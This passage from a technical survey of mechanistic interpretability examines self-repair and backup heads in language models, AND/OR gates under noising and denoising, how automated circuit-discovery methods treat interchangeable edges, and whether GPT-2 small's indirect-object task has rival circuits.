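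The effect of removing a part can differ greatly from what the part contributes when it is present. The name movers make the largest direct contribution to predicting the right name, yet removing them barely changes the network's performance. In one of the minimality tests, Wang and colleagues removed the last name mover after removing the other two, and the score rose slightly, from 1.91 to 2.11. Someone who saw only that result would conclude that the head worked against the right answer.

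The effect also occurs outside GPT-2. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model with seven billion parameters, on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred word. They also measured its total effect, which is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt. The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, since later layers also lose an input they may depend on. In most layers it was often smaller, because later layers changed their behaviour and made up for some of the loss. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more.

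In the middle layers this self-repair restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of the repair came from late MLP layers that normally lower the preferred word's logit, and lower it less when earlier layers have raised it less, so the figure doesn't show that a second circuit could do 70% of the job. Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to a logit and a later MLP layer subtracts 4. If we remove the attention layer, the MLP layer no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by 6 instead of 10. The network appears to have repaired 40% of the damage, although no other component has supplied the answer. At layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation was of this kind.

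Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still self-repairs, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it could still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may sometimes break components by accident and so reward robustness, but they call this conjecture.

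These findings are now several years old and concern models far smaller than today's best. McGrath and colleagues also worked with whole layers, so they didn't identify which heads compensate. Research on self-repair has continued in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). The indirect-object circuit has become a standard test case. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) calls it a landmark, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses the same task partly because so much earlier work was available for comparison. But the gaps that Wang and colleagues reported are a good reason not to treat their list of heads for GPT-2 small as final. When they briefly examined the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, they found that some of the heads acting on the output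 attended to neither name.

### Telling AND from OR

Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads as a kind of OR gate, where either input is enough. Noising patches corrupted activations into a run on the original, or clean, prompt, while denoising patches clean activations into a run on the corrupted prompt. They show why the direction matters with a small example in which heads A and B affect the output only through a component C. In the table, 1 means that a head has its clean value and 0 that it has its corrupted one. The last column adds a third arrangement, in which C sums its inputs.

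| A | B | How to produce this state | C if AND | C if OR | C if a sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clean run | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Noise A, or denoise B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Noise B, or denoise A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising compares the middle rows with the top one, and denoising compares them with the bottom one. In the AND column, the middle rows differ from the top but not from the bottom, so noising detects both heads and denoising detects neither. The OR column shows the reverse. For the sum, both experiments detect both heads.

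Neither noising nor denoising is enough alone to identify a head's role. Noising one input to an OR gate has no effect, but neither does noising an irrelevant head. A head that matters only under noising is probably an input to an AND gate, and one that matters only under denoising is probably an input to an OR gate. If a head matters under both, its effect probably adds to those of the other heads.

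Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this rule to sort the edges in GPT-2 small. They ran the same search with noising and with denoising and compared the resulting lists of edges. To check the labels, they removed one or two edges into the same component. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR edge did very little. On the store sentences, the OR gates nearly always joined heads from the same group in Wang and colleagues' circuit, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The AND gates mostly joined heads from different groups. We would expect this if heads in the same group can stand in for each other.

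The labels depend on the lengths of the two lists. If the noising list is much longer, many edges that add their effects will be missing from the denoising list and will be mislabeled as AND edges. Chen and colleagues made the lists equally long, which worked reasonably well in their tests but isn't guaranteed to be right.

Both experiments also miss some arrangements. Suppose C passes on the answer if at least two of its three inputs are clean. Noising any one input leaves two clean, so C still passes on the answer. Denoising any one input makes only that input clean, so C doesn't pass on the answer. All three inputs therefore look irrelevant, although any two of them form a minimal circuit with C. A researcher has to change two inputs at once to find these circuits. Chen and colleagues say that any circuit breaks down into AND, OR and sum gates, but here that would mean inventing intermediate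 gates that the network may not contain.

Researchers usually say that noising tests necessity and denoising tests sufficiency. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, labels its patching modes this way. These labels work for a single component but not for groups. In an OR gate with inputs A and B, neither input is necessary on its own, but having at least one of them is.

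### How automated searches choose an edge

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Most newer searches are automatic, and they differ in how they treat edges that can replace each other. Chen and colleagues compared several of these searches on a toy network in which A and B each output 1, or 0 after ablation. C receives their total, x, and outputs max(0, x − 1) if it is an AND gate, min(1, x) if it is an OR gate, and x if it is a sum.

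ACDC, from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), is a greedy search that begins with every edge in the network. It works backwards from the output, testing each edge by giving it a corrupted activation. It usually measures the effect with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of word probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If removing an edge increases the divergence from the full network by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes it permanently.

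In the OR gate, which edge ACDC keeps depends on the arbitrary order in which it visits the edges into a component. If it tests A's edge first, it removes that edge because B still supplies the answer. It then keeps B's edge because nothing is left to replace it. If it tested B's edge first, it would keep A's instead.

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, is much faster because it estimates the effects of all edges at once. If an edge carries a in the clean run and a′ in the corrupted run, the estimated effect of corrupting it is

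(a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a,

where L is the score and the second factor is how steeply L changes with a. EAP then ranks the edges and keeps the highest. In the clean run of the OR gate, x is 2 and the output has levelled off at 1, so the slope is zero. EAP gives both edges a score of zero and drops both, which leaves a circuit that can't do the task. It makes no arbitrary choice between them because it misses the whole gate.

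EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024, adds integrated gradients to EAP by averaging the slope over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one. If A and B rise together from 0 to 1, x goes from 0 to 2. The OR gate's slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. The table compares the size of the two estimates with the real effect of removing one input.

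| Arrangement | Real effect | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| OR | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

EAP-IG detects the OR gate but gives both of its edges the same score, ½. If the limit on circuit size leaves room for only one of them, the choice depends on how the program breaks ties or, in a real network, on tiny differences in the estimates. The AND gate's edges also score ½, so these scores don't show whether a circuit needs both edges or just one.

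Other methods learn which edges to keep. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues published in 2024, gives every edge a mask between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of clean and corrupted activation passing through it. Training adjusts all the masks together so that a circuit with few edges matches the full network, and each mask ends up either on or off. In the OR gate, any two masks that add up to 1 give the full output. If the size penalty depends on the sum of the masks, all these combinations are equally good. Chen and colleagues found that the masks' starting values determined which edge remained.

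DiscoGP, published by Yu and colleagues in 2024, learns masks for individual weights as well as edges. Its training also rewards a circuit if the rest of the network can't do the task without it. In the OR gate this favours keeping both edges, since either one left outside could still supply the answer. But training also rewards small circuits, which favours dropping an edge. If the reward for size is strong enough that one edge is dropped, the starting values can again determine which one, because the two are still interchangeable. Chen and colleagues class both DiscoGP and Edge Pruning as methods that recover only part of an OR gate.

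Their own remedy is to score each edge under both noising and denoising, which keeps both edges of an OR gate. They tested it by running each search with 30 random seeds and counting how many edges differed between pairs of circuits. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the store sentences, adding denoising reduced the average difference by about 90 edges for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. EAP improved little because it leaves out interchangeable edges every time. Its stability therefore doesn't show that it has found the only circuit.

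For ACDC and Edge Pruning, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the originals, so a faithfulness score couldn't have revealed the missing edges. Including both alternatives in one fuller circuit makes the result more repeatable, but the circuit is no longer minimal.

Current benchmarks mostly don't test whether rival circuits remain. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has one track for finding circuits and another for finding the variables of an algorithm inside a network. In the circuit track, gradient-based scores and learned masks did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), on a competition that used MIB, reports that the score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Two duplicate circuits would get the same score, and a method wouldn't be penalized for missing one of them. InterpBench uses planted circuits as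 the correct answers, so it marks an equally good alternative as a mistake.

The most effective entries in the competition combined several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable. Both are sensible ways to get a more faithful circuit. But a component's contribution can be unstable because another component sometimes performs its function, so filtering may remove the edges that would reveal a rival circuit.

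### What the faithfulness score measures

Scores for a single fixed circuit also vary, as the range from below zero to above 100% for the indirect-object circuit showed. Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into any such score: how finely to divide the network; whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths; what values to substitute; which token positions to change; whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it; and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. They compared seven well-known studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

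Whether an experiment ablates components or edges affects whether it can single out one circuit. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. This leaves each head in the circuit free to send its output to any other head in the circuit, including along connections that the circuit leaves out. Two circuits with the same heads but different connections would therefore get the same score. Ablating edges blocks the connections that a circuit leaves out, so it can distinguish between the two.

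The direction of patching matters for a similar reason. To test whether a circuit is enough, we could run the clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run the corrupted prompt and restore everything inside it. But if the second test restores whole components, their clean signals can also travel through edges that aren't in the circuit. A circuit with a missing connection might then pass the second test and fail the first.

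The replacement values also matter, because replacing activations with their averages keeps the general signal for a name, while replacing them with zeros removes it. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

The result can even depend on whether averaging comes before or after dividing the circuit's score by the network's. Suppose the network scores 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, while the circuit scores 4 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.75 for the circuit and 2.25 for the network, or 122%. Dividing first gives 100% and 300%, which average 200%. Neither average shows that the circuit matched the network on one sentence and scored three times as high on the other.

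### Inputs on which a published circuit fails

A circuit can match the network well on average and still fail badly on some inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits for such failures. One is the indirect-object circuit, another completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year, and the third predicts the next parameter in the description of a Python function. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the network's on the resulting million pairs.

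| Circuit | Average divergence | Exceeded by 1% of pairs | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The indirect-object circuit's worst failures often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. They suggest this may be because parts of the network outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary sentences and become active in romantic ones. The circuit would then be incomplete for the task as Wang and colleagues defined it, even though it did well on average. Alternatively, romantic words may only change the network's predictions for the next word. KL divergence covers every possible word, so a circuit can score badly on it and still give "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

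The corrupted prompts caused some of the failures. For the Python circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit then tended to predict "file", although the clean prompt didn't contain it. The ablated components had introduced it, so they weren't as neutral as the test assumes. This study also mixed prompts more freely than earlier studies, so the clean and corrupted sentences could mention different objects and places. That made the test harsher, but the romantic pattern had been even clearer in earlier runs with a fixed corrupted prompt.

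The later-year circuit performed best. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the network's. Its largest errors occurred when the clean prompt had a late year, such as 94, and the corrupted prompt ended in 01, which allows almost any answer.

Sampling can put an upper bound on how common such failures are. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,282 independent samples are enough to estimate, with 95% confidence, a level of error that at most 5% of inputs exceed. This doesn't bound how large the error is on those inputs. Their dataset had only eight objects, so the samples could not have included a rare trigger outside that list.

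### What a successful intervention establishes

If noising a component spoils the answer, the component is causally relevant on those prompts, for whatever differs between the clean and corrupted versions. Under a monotonic standard, a loss larger than the tolerance also means that every faithful circuit must contain the component. Rival circuits can still exist, because they may differ in everything else. If denoising a component restores the answer, the component's clean value is sufficient, given the rest of the network. Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the whole circuit is sufficient.

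A circuit can pass all of these tests and still have a rival. Take the network with duplicate circuits C₁ and C₂, and suppose that C₂ compensates for most but not all of the damage when C₁ is impaired. Noising a part of C₁ lowers the score a little, so the part is causally relevant. Denoising C₁ restores the answer, and C₁ still works when everything else is ablated. These results are good evidence for C₁ but don't reveal C₂, because none of the experiments tests whether another circuit could do the same task. A researcher would find C₂ only by disabling all of C₁ and studying what still works, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers, or by searching for a second circuit that avoids the first. Such searches have since found faithful circuits for the same task that share few edges.

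## Searches for a second circuit, and whether it is a different mechanism

The most direct way to look for a rival circuit is to find one circuit and then search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this in GPT-2 small and found pairs of circuits that each handle the store sentences perfectly but share very few edges. They conclude that one behaviour can have many mechanisms. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who sorted edges into AND and OR gates.) Makou and colleagues also found many circuits for one task, but conclude that the circuits all carry out the same computation.

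### A penalty for reusing edges

Chen and colleagues started from DiscoGP, the search that learns which edges to keep. Each of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,500 edges has an adjustable number, l, and the search turns it into a value σ(l) between 0 and 1 that is higher the more it favours keeping the edge. Training then minimises

L = L_fidelity + λ₁L_sparsity + λ₂L_complete + λ₃L_overlap,

where the λs set how much each term counts. The fidelity term is low when the circuit does the task alone. The sparsity term is the average of σ(l) over all edges, so it favours small circuits. The completeness term is low when the rest of the network can't do the task. The overlap term is the new part. It adds up σ(l) over only those edges that earlier circuits already use, and divides by the total number of edges. Reusing an edge therefore costs more than using a fresh one, but the search can still do it if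 the edge helps enough.

The researchers ran each circuit with every edge outside it set to zero. They counted an answer as right if the circuit gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the network without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

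A and B share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in either. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46, roughly half as many. Without the penalty, two runs that differed only in their random seed overlapped by 18.5%. On a Python task and several grammar tests, the penalised search again found pairs with overlaps of 5% to 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

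Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times for the store sentences. The 20 circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. With different seeds and no penalty, 20 edges appeared in all of them. They take the shrinking intersection as evidence against a common core, but the intersection of 20 noisy lists would shrink even if there were one. If every edge of a real core had a 90% chance of appearing in each list, only about 12% of the core would appear in all 20. Eleven shared edges is also far more than chance would produce, since random lists of this size would almost never have even one edge in common.

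Those 11 edges also get more than 90% of the sentences right by themselves. With a 10% tolerance on accuracy, each of the 20 circuits is therefore the same small faithful circuit plus unnecessary edges, much like the circuits in tiny networks that differed only in a spare neuron. None of the 20 is minimal. If the tolerance is too tight for the 11 edges to pass, the 20 circuits may contain different minimal circuits, but checking this would require pruning each one until no more edges could be removed.

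The low overlap is also limited to edges, so circuits A and B mostly differ in how they connect the same heads and MLP layers. A uses 68% of the network's components and B uses 73%, and they share 64% of the components that either one uses. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 54%.

### An easy standard lets in more circuits

Preferring "Mary" to "John" is a weak requirement, because a circuit can meet it and still give both names a tiny probability, or rank a hundred other words above them. A stricter requirement should leave fewer circuits, and Chen and colleagues found that it does. They ran Edge Pruning with two different training goals, choosing the right name and matching the full network's probabilities for every possible next word.

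| Task and training goal | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Store sentences, right name | 0.064 | 98.7% |
| Store sentences, all probabilities | 0.340 | 97.0% |
| Python task, right name | 0.109 | 99.8% |
| Python task, all probabilities | 0.344 | 88.3% |

For the store sentences, the stricter goal raised the lowest overlap more than fivefold. The circuits were also larger, averaging 499 edges instead of 320, but size doesn't explain the rise, because sets that small would hardly overlap by chance. Chen and colleagues call the greater agreement only apparent stability, and think it arises because the search has to keep edges that matter for general output rather than for the task. They may be right, but that also means much of the disagreement between circuits arises because the task constrains them so little. An overlap of 0.340 is still far from 1,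 so the stricter goal doesn't single out one circuit either.

The choice of ablation matters at least as much. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC several times with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. When ACDC replaced the values on removed edges with values from another sentence, 174 of the 608 edges found in any circuit appeared in all of them (29%). When it replaced them with zeros, only 302 of 6,951 did (4%). Zeroing also created some of the rival circuits in the tiny networks.

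### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues tested every smaller combination of the 11 shared edges and found a three-edge circuit that gets 86.7% of the store sentences right. Its edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to attention head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is in the eleventh layer because layers and heads are numbered from zero.

The wiring suggests how such a small circuit could work. A head has separate inputs that determine where it attends and what it copies, and the circuit keeps only an edge to the input for what to copy. The other inputs receive zeros, so the head should attend to all words equally. "John" occurs twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so the head's output should contain about twice as much "John". Head 10.7 is also one of the two negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, which lower the scores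 of the names they attend to. It would therefore lower the score of "John" more than that of "Mary", leaving "Mary" with the higher score.

If this is right, the circuit works by penalising whichever name occurs more often. In the intact network, the same head attends mainly to "Mary" and works against the right answer. The three-edge circuit would then be a product of zero ablation, and we would learn very little from it about how GPT-2 handles the sentence. An easy check is to add a sentence that makes both names occur twice. The circuit should then do no better than guessing, whereas the full network still gets about three-quarters of those sentences right.

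Chen and colleagues use this circuit to argue that no edge is essential. Removing any one of the three from the full network leaves at least 99.8% accuracy, but removing any two leaves about 31%. Under a monotonic standard, this would prove that rival circuits exist, because each pair would be a blocking set of individually dispensable edges. However, zero-ablation accuracy isn't guaranteed to be monotonic. The 31% is also below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged network must choose the wrong name more often than the right one. It is also unclear why two cuts along a single path should do so much damage when one does little or none. Without its edge to the output, head 10.7 can act only through the MLP layer just after it and the final layer. The result should be checked before other work relies on it.

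They also forbade the search from using any of the three edges. It failed to find an accurate circuit on the full set of sentences, with an average accuracy of 52.3%, but succeeded on each half when they split the sentences by the order of the names. They conclude that the three edges look essential only because researchers treat the two kinds of sentence as one task. But the split makes the task much easier. In one half, which has sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is always the first name, and in the other half it is always the second. A circuit that only tracks position could get every sentence in one half right without noticing which name was repeated. These circuits meet the standard for a different behaviour, so they aren't rivals for the original one.

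### What the failure without circuit A implies

Removing circuit A leaves the network at 46.2%, no better than guessing, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges are still in place (the two circuits share only 96). If B were an independent way to do the task, the network should still be able to do it.

Perhaps B needs some of the 96 edges it shares with A. A and B could then be two ways of connecting the same few critical edges, which would be consistent with 11 edges appearing in all 20 circuits. Alternatively, B's other 1,193 edges may work alone but not in the network without A, where about 30,000 other edges are also active and could interfere with them. Under a monotonic standard, this second explanation is impossible, and the failure without A would prove that every faithful circuit shares at least one edge with A. Under zero ablation, both explanations remain possible. Running B without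 the 96 shared edges would help decide between the two explanations, because B would fail if it needed those edges.

Either way, circuit B doesn't take over when circuit A is removed, whereas backup heads did preserve the behaviour when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. Chen and colleagues say their circuits differ from backup heads because they are all present and active in normal operation, rather than becoming active only after part of the network is disabled. But a circuit can be active in the intact network without being able to produce the answer there, and its accuracy when run alone measures neither its activity nor its ability there.

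The search was very unlikely to find two independent duplicates, even if they existed. In the imagined network with duplicate circuits C₁ and C₂, removing C₁ does no harm because C₂ still works. The completeness term penalises a circuit that can be removed without harm, so it would push the search towards a circuit that includes parts of both. A search for true duplicates should drop the completeness term and keep the overlap penalty.

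Near-chance accuracy after a removal is also weaker evidence about the circuit than it seems. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing the circuits of five other tasks. For circuits of whole components found with EAP-IG, the average difference was only 0.7 percentage points. Many of these components evidently matter for almost everything the model does. Circuits A and B consist of edges, which may be more specific, but a fair test would compare the damage from removing each circuit with the damage from removing equally large sets of edges that matter for other tasks.

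### Does a counting argument prove that rivals exist?

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that faithful circuits with little overlap should exist. Suppose four edges add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to a score. The edges that add 1 and 4 contribute 5 in total, and so do the edges that add 2 and 3, although the two pairs share no edges. With more edges, the number of subsets grows much faster than the number of distinguishable totals, so matches like this become unavoidable.

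In a real network, an edge contributes to several scores on each of many sentences, so its contribution is a long list of numbers. For every circuit of a given size, the proof adds up the lists of its edges and sorts the totals into boxes of width δ. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits land in the same box. If a box holds more circuits than can overlap heavily with any single circuit, two circuits in that box share few edges. Suppose the network's preferred answer always leads the next best by at least γ. Then a circuit that changes every score by less than γ/2 gives the same answers as the network.

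The argument leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that makes each component's effect depend on everything else in the residual stream. It also assumes that every answer has the margin γ, and that the effects of edges approximately add up (local linearity). Local linearity is the hardest of these to accept, because adding up separate effects works well for small changes, but circuit A switches off more than 96% of the network's edges. Self-repair is also direct evidence that effects don't simply add, since removing one component changes what others contribute.

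The argument has a more serious gap. Two circuits in the same box have scores close to each other, but both may be far from the network's. The proof concludes that the circuits are faithful by assuming that each one's scores are close to the network's, which the counting doesn't establish. The counting supports only the claim that if a very large number of circuits of the same size are faithful, some of them must share few edges. Whether so many are faithful is an empirical question.

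The counting argument doesn't obviously apply to GPT-2 small either. The proof uses one edge for each head and MLP layer, which gives 156 edges and about 9 × 10⁴⁶ subsets. With 100 test sentences and one score per sentence, dividing each score into only three ranges already gives 3¹⁰⁰ boxes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. There are more boxes than circuits, so two circuits need not share a box. The experiments used a much finer graph with far more subsets, so a version of the argument for that graph might work better.

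### Benchmarks with one right answer

Chen and colleagues object that two kinds of benchmark rest on the assumption that there is a single correct mechanism. Benchmarks based on Tracr compare the circuit a search finds with a planted one, and MIB gives higher scores to circuits that do the task with fewer parts.

The objection is strong for planted circuits, since some of the InterpBench networks seem to contain alternatives. It is weaker for MIB, whose scoring favors smaller circuits. That is a preference about how to describe a network, and it doesn't require a unique smallest circuit. A benchmark could avoid the problem by accepting any circuit that meets a fixed standard and giving extra credit to searches that find several.

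### Testing every subset of 12 neurons

A search can miss a rival circuit unless it tests every candidate, so Yavuz, in a single-author preprint, restricted his search to 12 neurons per question and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. Each question took two steps to answer. For "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify the main character as Simba, then his father's killer as Scar. Yavuz also asked the model who the main character was, and copied the 12 neurons' activations from that question into the two-step one. This often changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba", but copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

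He then looked for disjoint subsets, meaning two groups with no neuron in common, that could each flip the answer.

| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped by disjoint subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

A few neurons were usually enough to flip an answer. The smallest subset that did so had between one and eight, depending on the question and the model.

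Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the intermediate one. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where this difference was below 4, and for 4 of the 13 where it was larger. He chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and describes the finding as exploratory.

Simple arithmetic could produce this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, and many pairs of such groups don't overlap. If the lead is 7.5, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight out of 12 must overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, and only the size of the lead differs. Yavuz found that adding up single-neuron effects predicted the effects of subsets fairly well, so this probably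 explains much of the pattern.

These results therefore concern how many ways there are to push an answer over a threshold. That matters for controlling a model, but two groups of neurons can each spoil an answer without being separate mechanisms for producing it. The disjoint subsets also passed only a test on logits. When Yavuz checked the text that Qwen3-1.7B generated for four small subsets on the Lion King question, all four produced "Simba", but they shared two neurons, so they weren't disjoint. Patching with activations from unrelated questions also damaged the right answers considerably, so some of the effect is general disruption.

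In his experiment on capital cities, 12 neurons supplied a near-constant signal. Giving them values from other questions had almost no effect, but the group passed every other check. The neurons' effects added up almost perfectly, and the same group worked on new questions, where zeroing it cut the model's margin by 24%. For 8 of the 10 original questions, the group contained disjoint subsets, and zeroing any one of them did half the damage of zeroing the whole group. A signal that is nearly the same on every question will transfer to every question, so good transfer doesn't show that a circuit contains the computation that produces the answer.

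### Circuits that differ but transfer

Makou and colleagues relied heavily on transfer to argue that their circuits shared a mechanism. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. For example, after "A B C D", some other words and then "A B C" again, a model should predict "D". Four conditions each drew words from a different band of frequency in the training data, and a fifth sampled all the bands in proportion to frequency. They ran ACDC on three sets of sequences for each condition in five Pythia models, which gave the 75 circuits.

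Repeating the search changed the edges almost as much as changing the words did. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 0.385 on average, and two from different bands by 0.366. The difference was no more than 0.032 in any model.

A transfer test takes a circuit found with one kind of input and runs it on another. Makou and colleagues built a core from the edges that appeared in all five conditions, then added the remaining edges from one band and measured how much accuracy rose on each band. If the edges from the rare-word band had a function specific to rare words, they should help rare words most. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the gain transferred, compared with 81% in the smallest model.

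It is not certain which edges were added. The paper describes them as edges found in only one band, but the gains match the whole gap between the core and the full circuit in every model. In another of its analyses, edges from a single condition add almost nothing once the more widely shared ones are in place. The added set may have included edges shared by two, three or four conditions, which would be expected to transfer well.

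The evidence for the shared edges is stronger. The strict core, which contains only edges that appear in all five conditions, recovers 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. But a core of edges that appear in at least three conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. So one set of edges is enough for both rare and common words. The same held for a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject.

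Circuits can look much better than this under a looser test. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges in the circuit, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge from any component that contributes at least one edge. For the strict core, Makou and colleagues found that source-level evaluation raised accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. Different circuits can all look faithful under source-level evaluation because it restores the same missing edges to each of them. The circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* don't have this problem, since Chen and colleagues kept only the selected edges.

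### Do the tests detect different mechanisms?

To check that the test could find a difference, Makou and colleagues built a case where they knew there was one. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer after the other. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of these, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and memorised answers depended on MLP layers.

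The same search and comparison gave very different results here. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. This is good evidence that the tests can detect two mechanisms when a network uses different ones for different inputs.

It doesn't show that they can detect two mechanisms that both work on the same inputs. If the search happened to return the duplicate circuits C₁ for rare words and C₂ for common ones, each would transfer perfectly to the other's words, because each does the whole task. The transfer test would correctly find no specialisation, but the network would still have two mechanisms.

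The interchange test has a similar limit. Makou and colleagues ran the model on a sequence of common words, copied the residual stream at the final position into a run on rare words, and checked whether the model now gave the common-word answer. It did at least 94% of the time in models above 70 million parameters, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one. But these figures come from the layer where swaps worked best, which was the last layer in two of those four models and fairly late in the others. By then the residual stream probably already contains the answer. Two different mechanisms could both write "D" there, and later layers would read it the same way. To compare the mechanisms, the swaps would have to be made at earlier steps, before the answer is available.

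The transfer comparison could also have missed small differences. Depending on the model, it had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for a circuit on its own band, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Makou and colleagues did find such an advantage, of 1.6 to 2.9 points, in all five models. They attribute it to the ablation method, because it vanished when they ablated with zeros and was no longer statistically significant when they ablated with averages. But with zeros, the larger models could barely do the task, so there was little room for a difference. With averages, the measured advantage in the three largest models was bigger, at about 5 to 7 points, but the results were too noisy to rule out chance. A weak specialisation for word frequency is therefore still possible.

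### Many mechanisms, or many descriptions of one

Chen and colleagues show that many lists of edges pass an accuracy test under zero ablation, and Makou and colleagues show that one list can serve for every word band. Both findings can be true of the same network. Neither team has shown that a network contains two mechanisms for the same inputs, or that it contains only one. Makou and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results and distinguish three sources of variation: an unstable search, several minimal circuits, and real redundancy in the model. They write that only targeted removal of several circuits would give evidence specific to real redundancy.

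For the store sentences, the evidence so far favours the view that the circuits are different descriptions of a largely shared mechanism. All 20 circuits contain the same 11 edges, which do most of the task on their own. The network fails without circuit A even though most of B remains, and circuits agree more when they have to match the network more closely. Low overlap between circuits is only weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used two search methods on the same tasks, and the circuits they returned overlapped by only 0.23 on average. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the search method can evidently alter a circuit more than changing the task does.

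A better experiment would first prune A and B until each is minimal, judging the pruned circuits by the full set of output probabilities and replacing removed values with values from other sentences instead of zeros. It would then remove three groups of edges separately, starting from the intact network each time: those only A uses, those only B uses and those they share. The published test removed A's own 1,062 edges and the 96 shared ones together, so we can't tell from it which group mattered.

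| Test | A's and B's own edges are padding | They are two routes for one computation | They run two different algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A's own edges | Still works | Still works | Still works |
| Remove A's and B's own edges | Still works | Fails | Fails |
| Keep only one circuit's own edges working, and use sentences on which the algorithms disagree | Same mistakes | Same mistakes | Different mistakes |

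The table applies only if no third circuit can produce the behaviour. With 20 circuits, the researcher may have to remove the edges of several before the behaviour fails. If removing A's own edges breaks the network while B's are still in place, none of the three columns applies. B would then work only when the rest of the network is silent, and the network wouldn't rely on it.

For the last row, sentences in which both names occur twice would distinguish a circuit that penalises the more frequent name from one that avoids the last subject. If both circuits make the same mistakes, another test is to take an intermediate signal from a run of A alone, such as the signal that "John" has been repeated, and insert it at the corresponding point in a run of B alone. If B still answers correctly, the two circuits share at least that step. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the two signals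 may encode the same information in different formats.

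## Repeated discovery and statistical tests

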